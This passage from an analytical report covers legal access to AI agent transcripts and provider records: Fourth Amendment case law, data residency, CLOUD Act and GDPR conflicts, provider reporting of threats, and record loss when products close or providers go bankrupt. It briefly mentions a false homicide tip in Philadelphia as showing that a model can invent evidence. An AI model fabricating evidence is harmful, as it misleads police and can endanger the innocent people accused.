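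Justice Alito warned in dissent that the majority's logic could also protect a person's Amazon purchases and Google searches, which he thinks fall under the third-party doctrine. Justice Barrett wrote that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his movements to Google. Other lawyers expect the ruling to change less. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it mainly a modest extension of an earlier case, and Best Lawyers points out that the holding covers only location data, though the reasoning also fits chat logs.

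An agent's transcript may have a stronger claim to protection than a chat because it often contains copies of the emails, documents and calendars that the majority listed. But it can also contain records of purchases, one of Alito's examples, and a provider's classifier labels look more like the company's own business records. I expect courts to protect the text of prompts and tool results, but I am much less certain about the rest.

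If the Stored Communications Act already requires a warrant, the constitutional argument matters mostly after police have broken the rules, because courts can exclude evidence from an unconstitutional search, but the Act itself doesn't provide for excluding content. Even after an unconstitutional search, a court may admit the evidence if officers relied on the warrant in good faith, as the trial court did in *Chatrie* after finding the warrant defective. The Supreme Court left the warrant's validity to the appeals court.

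### When the provider doesn't have the text

ZDR and the customer-held schemes of 2026 change whom police have to ask.

| Arrangement | What the model provider can give police | Where else the text may be |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retention | Prompts and outputs, until they expire | Deployer or platform |
| ZDR | Account details, plus any flagged content and labels it kept | Deployer or platform, if either kept a log |
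| Provider's storage, customer's key | Readable text while the key works, encrypted text afterwards | Customer's own log |
| Customer's cloud storage | Account details and, at OpenAI, an index and the category and severity of any alert | Customer's storage, which a cloud company runs |

An innocent deployer benefits from holding the only copy of its records. A law firm that does so finds out when police want its files and can ask a court to protect confidential material. If the provider also had a copy, a court could order the provider to hand it over and forbid it from telling the firm.

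A guilty deployer also benefits. If the company that sent the fake invoices has the only transcript, asking it to preserve the transcript would also warn it. Destroying the transcript would normally be a crime, but someone facing a long sentence for fraud might take the risk. Anthropic's practice of sending the authorities to the business customer first makes sense for the law firm but would be a mistake in this case.

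Police who don't want to warn a company can get a warrant to search its premises and seize its computers, or they can serve the cloud provider that runs its storage, which could preserve the files without the company's help. If the company controls the encryption key, though, the provider may be able to supply only unreadable text. US companies can't refuse to hand over records by claiming a right against self-incrimination, but individuals sometimes can, and courts disagree about whether police can force a suspect to reveal a password.

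Regulators face a similar problem under the AI Act, because it's unclear whether the AI Office's power to order retention could make a provider start saving prompts that it had promised a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer it would delete.

### When should a provider call the police?

US law generally stops communication services from voluntarily giving police the content of messages, except in emergencies or cases involving child abuse material. Another exception covers content that a provider obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime, according to an older text of the law reproduced by the Berkman Klein Center. A provider would have trouble arguing that it found the content inadvertently if its classifier was looking for that crime.

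Providers already report child abuse material far more often than governments request user data. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Anthropic sent 15,079. The dispute in 2026 has been about reporting threats of violence, where providers have more discretion.

Scrutiny of OpenAI's decisions about alerting police intensified after an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling police, because it hadn't seen a credible and imminent threat. The family of a critically injured victim sued, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Staff had urged OpenAI to alert police about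 some violent conversations, but its leaders didn't always do so, according to *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

In April, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. More than 200 AI messages are in evidence in the case against the accused gunman. Fortune (2026) reports that the state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes. OpenAI replied that it had proactively shared information with police, and that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available online and had not encouraged harm.

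Supporters of earlier alerts argue that the provider may be the only one who knows about a plan, that banning an account doesn't stop an attack, and that an unnecessary police visit does much less harm than a shooting. Police can also combine the warning with things the provider doesn't know, such as whether the person owns a gun.

Opponents argue that most people who write about violence are venting, writing fiction or asking for help. If one in 1,000 flagged users were planning an attack and a police visit stopped half of those attacks, officers would have to visit 2,000 people to prevent one. Some of those visits could go badly, and people who fear them may stop telling anyone about violent thoughts. Providers also make mistakes. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed about 42,000 of the bans after 398,000 appeals, or roughly one in ten appeals. Wrongly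 reporting a user to police could do more harm than wrongly banning one, because the user may face armed officers rather than just lose an account.

Requiring an imminent threat seems too strict when someone has described a specific target and started to prepare. Agent records may show that a user not only talked about violence but also bought materials or researched a victim's routine. A person should still check the record before anyone calls the police, because the user may not have written the alarming text, and the false homicide tip in Philadelphia shows that a model can invent evidence.

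Some reporting to the authorities is now less voluntary. In mid-2026, the US government lifted restrictions on Anthropic's strongest models after the company agreed to report malicious activity to the government, according to DW's account of a letter from the commerce secretary. The government could reimpose the restrictions. The agreement may create a problem for prosecutors, because the Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company that searches on the government's behalf. A defendant could argue that Anthropic did this when it scanned his agent's transcripts.

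## Where records are stored and whose law applies

Suppose a German engineering firm rents a purchasing agent from a US provider. The provider stores the agent's transcripts in Frankfurt and runs the model in Sweden, and the agent orders drill bits from a supplier in Japan. Four countries' laws can apply to the records of this one order. German police can search the data centre in Frankfurt. Swedish authorities have power over the servers that run the model, where the text is briefly readable. A US court can order the provider to hand over records it controls. The supplier's own record of the order falls under Japanese law.

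Customers can influence some of this through data residency, a provider's commitment to store, and sometimes process, data in a chosen country or region. This can determine where transcripts are stored and where the model runs, but not where the provider is based or where the agent does its work.

### What data residency covers

OpenAI lets API customers choose one of ten regions for each project. It offers local storage in all ten but runs models locally only in the US, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. In the other seven (Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK), OpenAI may process and temporarily store content outside the region. A British company's uploaded files would stay in the UK, but prompts that quote them could go abroad each time the agent calls the model. The European region covers the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so a German customer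 cannot choose Germany alone.

A customer who wants to store data in any region except the US needs OpenAI's approval for limits on abuse monitoring, usually zero data retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both normally keep prompts out of the abuse-monitoring log, so the data stored in the region is mostly application state, such as uploaded files.

Many agent records fall outside the commitment. OpenAI may store account details, usage statistics and other metadata anywhere, as long as they contain no customer content. The commitment also excludes other companies' products, so an email tool server in India would follow its operator's rules even if the project's region were Europe. OpenAI's list of eligible services omits saved conversations and hosted agents, the features that store the most complete transcripts.

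Local processing can also mean using an older model. In the Emirates, ChatGPT customers who want it can use only GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI.

| | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's own API | OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the company stores content | One of ten regions | US | The customer's chosen geography |
| Where customers can confine processing | US, Europe or the Emirates | US | One geography, or a US or EU zone |
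| Where processing can happen otherwise | Outside the region | Anywhere | Anywhere |

Anthropic's *Data residency* describes two settings for customers. One limits processing to the US and costs 10% more than the standard price. The other sets where data is stored, but the US is the only choice. Each reply includes a field showing where the model ran, which a deployer could save in its own log. A firm that wants Claude's records kept in Europe has to use Claude through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists European storage and processing as available on Amazon's and Google's clouds and "coming soon" on Microsoft's.

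A model reached through a European web address may run outside Europe. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that a Swedish deployment of Claude on Microsoft's cloud was of a type that allowed processing anywhere in the world.

For the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's, Microsoft stores data in the customer's geography whichever type of processing the customer chooses. Microsoft says this includes text kept for abuse monitoring, and that the employees who review text from deployments in the European Economic Area also work there. But developers have a reason to choose "Global" deployments, which have the weakest limits on where data is processed, because they get new models first. Administrators can block Global deployments.

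In May 2026, Microsoft's EU processing zone included Norway and Switzerland, which aren't EU members, and Microsoft may add more locations without notice. A firm that has promised clients to process their data only in EU countries would break that promise if a prompt were processed in Switzerland.

### A US warrant for records in Frankfurt

Suppose US investigators suspect that an employee of the German firm used the agent to buy parts for a company under US sanctions. They serve a warrant for the transcripts on the provider's head office in California, but the provider's European subsidiary holds the transcripts in Frankfurt.

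The CLOUD Act of 2018, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, requires a provider to preserve or disclose records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. Congress passed it in response to a case Microsoft won in 2016 by arguing that a US warrant couldn't reach emails stored in Ireland.

The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change a demand because it conflicts with foreign law. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer isn't a US person and doesn't live in the US, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies if it has a CLOUD Act agreement in force, as the UK and Australia do. The court then weighs the importance of the evidence, the penalties the provider would face abroad and whether investigators could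 get the records another way.

The EU and the US began negotiating such an agreement in 2019. If none is in force, the provider has to rely on comity, an older principle under which US courts consider other countries' interests but don't have to defer to them.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Whether Article 48 applies depends on who receives the order. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) that the article does not apply when a parent company receives a demand in its own country and asks its EU subsidiary for the data, as with the Frankfurt warrant.

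The subsidiary still has to comply with the rest of the GDPR when it sends the transcripts to California. It needs both a legal basis for disclosing personal data and a separate ground for sending the data outside the EU. The legal basis is harder to find. The EDPB doesn't accept a foreign demand as a legal basis by itself. Its guidance on direct requests says a company can't rely on a contract, consent will usually be inappropriate, and "legitimate interests" can be used only in exceptional cases. In an earlier opinion about one specific situation, the EDPB concluded that people's rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding foreign penalties.

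If the German firm is the controller and the provider its processor, the provider must also promptly tell the firm about the demand and follow its instructions. It can stay silent only if EU or member-state law forbids notice, so a US court's secrecy order wouldn't excuse it. If the provider hands over the transcripts against the firm's written instructions, it becomes a controller for that disclosure, as JD Supra explains, and would be directly responsible for it.

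The provider therefore risks contempt of court in the US if it refuses, and a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it complies. A company with its headquarters and most of its staff in the US will probably obey the US court.

If investigators served the warrant on the European subsidiary instead, Article 48 would apply. The EDPB advises companies in that position to refer foreign authorities to the national authority that handles treaty requests. Such requests can take many months. The investigators could use a preservation request to make the US parent keep the transcripts for up to 180 days, but if the treaty request took ten months, that protection would end about four months too early, so they would also need the German authorities to order preservation.

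### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The subsidiary could rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework to send the transcripts to California. Under this 2023 arrangement, the European Commission treats US companies that commit to certain privacy rules as giving adequate protection, so European companies can send them personal data without extra safeguards. The subsidiary would still need a separate legal basis for disclosing the data.

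The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework is also the third arrangement of its kind. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two in 2015 and 2020 because of US surveillance. The current one survived a challenge in a lower EU court in September 2025, but the French politician Philippe Latombe appealed on 31 October, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

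Critics gained another argument on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's removal of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member without cause. The FTC enforces the privacy promises companies make under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. The campaign group noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision approving the framework. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* argues that the whole structure has collapsed.

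EU and US officials both dispute this. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes a US official who sees no practical effect, because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. A Commission official said the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access. The EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the framework. In late November it was still in force, with more than 3,700 participants. Latombe's appeal was pending, and the campaigner Max Schrems, whose cases ended the earlier arrangements, was preparing another case.

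The commercial side matters for ordinary agent use because a German firm that buys Claude directly from Anthropic sends its stored content to the US. If the court struck the framework down, that firm would need another legal mechanism for the transfers, such as the Commission's standard contract clauses, and would have to assess whether US surveillance undermined the clauses' protection. A firm that stored its transcripts in Frankfurt would have fewer transfers to justify.

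Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US officials can also compel technology providers to help intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant for each target. The current authority lasts until March 2027. The related court ruling was still secret in late November, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026).

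### Laws that keep records in a country

Some countries restrict the export of records or require companies to keep a local copy. China does both. Operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle large volumes of personal data must store the data they collect in China within the country. Exports above certain thresholds need a government security assessment. In 2024, China exempted transfers needed for a person's own cross-border purchases and travel bookings, so the transfer may not need approval when an agent books a Chinese customer's flight abroad.

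The exemption doesn't extend to foreign police or courts. Under China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, companies need official approval before giving them data stored in China. Unlike the US provider, the operator of a Chinese tool server might therefore break its own country's law by giving data to a German prosecutor.

India has no general ban on exporting personal data, but some of its rules apply directly to agents. Since 2018, its central bank has required payment companies to store full transaction records only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of a cross-border payment. They may process a payment abroad but must then delete the foreign copy, normally within a day. Cybersecurity rules from 2022 also require companies to keep system logs for 180 days within Indian jurisdiction, although the government later accepted storage abroad if companies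 could still produce the logs on request. A deployer using OpenAI's Indian region would still need its own log to meet this requirement, because the limits on abuse monitoring keep prompts out of OpenAI's log.

These laws make it harder to reconstruct a task that crosses borders. Suppose the German firm's agent checks stock through a tool server in China and pays through a service in India. The tool's answer goes into the next prompt, so a copy reaches Frankfurt within seconds, and the firm can read it there whatever happens later in China. But only the tool server's log can show which request the server received and what it did next. If a dispute depends on that log, a German court may have to wait for Chinese approval to obtain it, and the log could be deleted first.

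A company can avoid exporting some records by running a separate agent in each country and passing on only the result, such as a price and a delivery date. The full transcript then stays where local law requires it. An investigator in Germany, however, sees only a summary and a shared trace identifier for records she can't open. An auditor in each country could read the local part and report whether it matched the others.

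### What the remedies prevent

Storing records in the region prevents routine transfers out of it and can satisfy a localisation law. It doesn't stop a US warrant for records stored in Frankfurt, because the CLOUD Act applies to whatever the provider controls, wherever it is stored. Local storage also puts the records within reach of the local police.

A German-owned provider offers stronger protection if it has no business in the US and runs a downloadable model on its own servers, because US investigators would then normally have to go through the German authorities. A German company with a US office could still receive a warrant. Congress wrote the CLOUD Act for providers "subject to jurisdiction of the United States", according to findings printed in the U.S. Code, and the procedure for challenging a demand expressly includes foreign providers. If a German provider resold a US company's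 model, its customers' prompts could also end up with a US company.

Buyers may pay more attention to which company operates a model than to whether that company can receive a warrant. InfoQ quotes an engineer who found OpenAI's models on Azure "much easier to get approved" in German companies than Claude, because Microsoft runs them itself while Anthropic still operates Claude. Microsoft and Anthropic are both US companies, so either could receive a US warrant.

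Customer-managed keys help only if the firm withdraws the key before the provider complies with the warrant, and a secrecy order could keep the firm from learning about the warrant. OpenAI's scheme has another weakness for a firm trying to avoid US jurisdiction, because the firm must keep its keys in, or sync them to, a key service run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all US companies.

International agreements on evidence make access to records lawful in both countries and usually faster. A CLOUD Act agreement with the EU would give the Frankfurt provider a clear way to challenge the warrant, and could let German police ask US providers directly for their suspects' prompts. In 2025 the EDPB knew of few agreements that allowed direct requests to companies, and the one example it gave wasn't yet in force.

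The EU is also claiming powers like those it objects to in the CLOUD Act. Its e-evidence regulation, due to apply from August 2026, will let authorities in one member state order a provider that serves the EU to produce records within ten days, wherever it stores them. A US provider could then face a German order that conflicts with US limits on disclosing content to foreign police. An EU-US agreement could resolve that conflict too, but it would not affect records in China.

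The German firm can reduce its exposure most by leaving less text with the provider. If it used zero data retention (ZDR), kept a log on its own servers in Germany, and had the agent avoid features that store data, investigators would have to go to the firm or the German authorities for most of the text. The firm would still have no control over the records in Japan, China or India.

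## What happens to records when a provider closes, is sold or ends a product

A customer that carefully chooses a retention period and storage region can still lose its records if the provider ends the product, is sold or runs out of money. When a product ends, the provider may still have the records, but customers lose access to them. After an acquisition, the buyer may inherit the records or the seller may delete them. In a bankruptcy, the provider may try to sell the records to pay its creditors.

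### When a product ends

OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that it would end Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, and switched it off on 9 August. The table, based on OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, shows what users had to do in those 31 days.

| Record | What the user had to do by 9 August |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | Nothing, because they stay in the ChatGPT account |
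| Bookmarks | Export them as a file and import it into another browser |
| Browsing history | Save or bookmark any page needed later |
| Open tabs | Bookmark them or copy their addresses |
| Cookies and sign-ins | Export them where possible, though other browsers generally can't use them |

Losing the history could matter most if someone later asks what the agent did, because the history shows which pages the browser opened, while the conversation shows what the user asked for. History didn't transfer automatically, and bookmarking a page saves its address but not the date of the visit or what the page displayed. OpenAI advised workplace administrators to ask staff to export their data, so an employee on leave until mid-August could have lost her bookmarks and history.

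OpenAI gave six months' notice before closing its Videos API, which let other companies' software generate videos. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it announced the closure on 24 March 2026 and shut the service down on 24 September. Before the shutdown, customers had 48 hours to download each video, and OpenAI then kept it for another 30 days to monitor for abuse. OpenAI now warns that customers may not have access after the shutdown, even within these periods. If an agent made a video on the last day, OpenAI could have kept a copy until 26 October that the customer could not download.

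Users of the Sora video app, which OpenAI discontinued on 26 April, could export their work. OpenAI promised to permanently delete their data after any final export period but didn't commit to offering one, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

OpenAI may still hold records from its Assistants API that customers can no longer read. Developers used the API to build agents whose conversations, called threads, stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI closed it on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice. The call that fetched a thread's messages no longer works, and OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* tells developers to use messages they stored themselves. But OpenAI still says it keeps Assistants data indefinitely unless the customer deletes it. If that is accurate, customers may not be able to delete their remaining threads without OpenAI's help, and a court could still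 order OpenAI to produce them.

Some developers think the data they stored in OpenAI's Assistants API is gone now that the API has shut down. In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one developer complained that OpenAI's notices had mentioned the end of the API but never the deletion of content. The developer knew about the closure but hadn't realised that their company still used the API. The missing instructions turned up in traces that the company had sent to Langfuse, an outside monitoring service.

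The same developer suggested blocking access a week before deleting anything, so that customers would notice while they could still recover their data. OpenAI planned a less drastic step for Evals, its service for testing models: existing tests would become read-only a month before the shutdown on 30 November.

Companies that build on another provider's service also have to pass the warning on to their customers. OpenWidget, which supplies chat assistants for websites, turned off its link to the Assistants API a day before OpenAI shut the API down. In *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026), last updated on 19 August, OpenWidget told customers to export their chat history from their OpenAI accounts before 26 August.

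### When another company buys the provider

If a buyer purchases the provider's shares, the provider remains the same legal company, so its contracts and privacy promises normally continue. If the buyer purchases only certain assets, the contracts and data have to move to a different company, and that transfer may need customers' agreement. Some buyers mainly want the staff, and the provider then closes the product.

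Humanloop ran a platform where companies managed prompts, tested AI applications and monitored their logs. After Anthropic acquired it, Humanloop (2025) announced on 13 August that customers had until 8 September to export their data. It had earlier promised customers that it would remove all their data from its servers and backups soon after closing.

After OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, whose service recorded how companies trained their models, customers had three months before the service shut down. Neptune (2025) promised not to give OpenAI any customer content or personal data, and to delete everything left on its hosted service on 5 March 2026. Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* gives the shutdown date as 6 March and confirms that nobody can recover the data.

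Deletion protected customers who didn't want an AI developer to see their work, especially if they used a rival's models, but it was worse for anyone who might need the records as evidence. A deployer might have considered the agent traces it sent to Humanloop its own log, but it would have lost them if it missed the deadline.

On 5 December 2025, Meta bought Limitless, which makes a wearable device that records and transcribes conversations. Users in the EU, the UK and several other countries had two weeks to download their data before Limitless deleted it. Users elsewhere could keep using the device if they accepted a new privacy policy (Siroker, 2025, *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*).

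### When the provider goes bankrupt

A US company that files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy usually keeps operating under court supervision. It still has its customers' records but can ask the court for permission to sell them. It typically chooses an opening bidder and holds an auction, and a judge then decides whether to approve the sale.

If a company's privacy policy bans the transfer of personal data to outsiders, US bankruptcy law allows the data to be sold only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a judge approves it after a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court, is appointed. Before approving the sale, the judge must consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

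The best-known precedent is the bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company with about 13 million customers. In June 2025 a judge approved its sale for $305 million to TTAM, a nonprofit run by 23andMe's co-founder. The *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held that the formal privacy policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing governs, not earlier promises. A company could therefore loosen its policy just before filing. The judge thought this risk was limited, because he also ruled that a permissive policy doesn't exempt a company from state privacy laws.

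The ombudsman wanted 23andMe to get each customer's consent before transferring their data. The court refused, partly because customers would be dealing with the same business, staff and privacy policy. The parties could also have avoided a transfer by restructuring 23andMe itself, at an estimated cost of $20 million. TTAM agreed to keep customers' deletion rights permanently, withhold personal data from insurers and accept limits on future sales. 23andMe and TTAM agreed to email current customers at least two days before the sale closed. Between the filing and the hearing, about 1.9 million people, roughly one customer in eight, deleted their accounts.

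FTC Chairman Ferguson (2025) wrote to the officials overseeing the 23andMe case that the company had to keep its privacy promises and that any buyer should expressly agree to follow them, but the FTC didn't impose any conditions. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center explains that a buyer can still change its policy later, though the FTC can act if the buyer gives too little notice or doesn't get proper consent.

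The ruling is a weaker precedent for a buyer with different plans for the data, because the judge relied heavily on the business continuing as before. This may be tested in the current case of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters and which filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The Justice Department's bankruptcy trustee, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for an ombudsman, but the company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

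The data comes from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million that belong to minors. *Character.AI pleite* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, citing the states' objection, that it includes conversations about suicide, as well as risk scores that the company's software gave to individual users. A company can therefore create a score to protect a vulnerable user and later try to sell it. If an agent provider went bankrupt, its records could also contain emails from people who had never used its product.

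The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI named it. It offered $10 million, or at most 48 cents per US account. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, and that 42 attorneys general have tried to block the sale. By 4 December the proposed price was $32 million for the app and data, according to *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (Novara Media, 2026). The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

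Business customers should have more protection than Character.AI's users. In the 23andMe case, the judge cited a Supreme Court principle that a bankrupt company can't own more than it did before bankruptcy. If the engineering firm's platform only stored transcripts on the firm's behalf, the platform would have no right to sell them. But this wouldn't help the firm much if the platform had dismissed the staff who could export them, or if the platform's cloud provider had closed its account over unpaid bills.

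### Weeks to export and years to keep

A deployer may have to keep records for months or years, but it often has only weeks to collect them.

| Product | Last day to export | Time from public notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 26 August 2026 | 1 year |
| Neptune | 5 March 2026 | 3 months |
| OpenAI's Atlas | 9 August 2026 | 31 days |
| Humanloop | 8 September 2025 | 26 days |
| Limitless, in the EU and UK | 19 December 2025 | 14 days |

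Suppose a firm creates records at a steady rate and must keep each one for six months. If its provider gives 31 days' notice of a shutdown, about 17% of the records the firm holds that day will expire before the shutdown. The firm will have to move the other 83%, along with any records its agents create in the meantime. If it must keep records for six years, it will have to move nearly 99% of those it holds that day, plus the new ones.

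The longer a record is kept, the more likely it also is that the product will close during that time. If a product had a 10% chance of closing each year, it would have about a 47% chance of closing within six years.

For a large fleet, copying the data could take up much of the notice period. At a steady one gigabit per second, six months of new text from 10,000 long runs a day would take about five hours to transfer, but a log of every full prompt would take about 20 days. The firm also needs time to choose where to move the data and to check the copy. Neptune was still adding migration guides in February 2026, less than three weeks before its shutdown.

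### Remedies and their limits

The most reliable remedy is to copy records continuously to storage that the deployer controls. If the provider then closes, the deployer loses at most the last few minutes or hours of records, and doesn't need advance warning to save the rest. The Langfuse traces worked this way, but Langfuse is also an outside company, so a deployer that relies on such a service should keep its own copy. The deployer has to start copying before anything goes wrong, and can copy only what the provider makes available.

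Open formats help because other software can read them. Neptune let customers export to Parquet, a widely used format for tables, and Atlas exported bookmarks as an ordinary web page. But a readable file can still lack important information. OpenAI's sample code for moving Assistants threads to its newer service copied the text and images in each message, but not the date or the tool calls. The encrypted reasoning that zero-retention customers store would become permanently unreadable if OpenAI destroyed its decryption keys.

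Since September 2025, the Data Act has given customers in the EU the right to switch cloud services. The right covers software that a provider runs for its customers, so it probably includes most hosted agent platforms. Under Article 25, a provider can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if a faster move isn't technically feasible. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching, including for moving the data out, which would eliminate the large fleet's $19,500 transfer bill.

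The right covers the customer's inputs, the outputs and related metadata, but providers can withhold trade secrets. They might use this exception to withhold safety scores or a model's full reasoning. Test versions offered for a limited time are exempt from the switching rules, which could exclude some agent features released as previews. The Data Act also doesn't require a company to keep a product running, and a bankrupt provider may have nobody left to carry out the switch.

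Escrow would protect against a provider's bankruptcy, as long as the deposits were recent and complete.

A contract can set a longer export period and require the provider to keep records readable after the service ends. It should also require the customer's confirmation before the provider deletes anything, because the customer may not discover that an export is incomplete until it opens the files. European data protection law already requires a processor to return or delete personal data, as the controller chooses, when its service ends. The controller needs to ask for the data's return before deletion begins.

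Small customers usually have to accept standard terms, and even a well-written contract may not protect them if the provider goes bankrupt. US law lets a bankrupt company reject many of its contracts. The customer can then claim damages, but it may recover only part of the money and still not get the records.

Exit terms also do little for people outside the contract, such as a job applicant whom an agent rejected, because nobody has to tell them that the platform is closing. They depend on the deployer to save the evidence. The AI Act requires deployers to keep only the logs they control, so a deployer might argue that it never controlled the logs on a platform that later closed. That argument would be weak if the deployer had received 30 days' notice and could have downloaded the logs.
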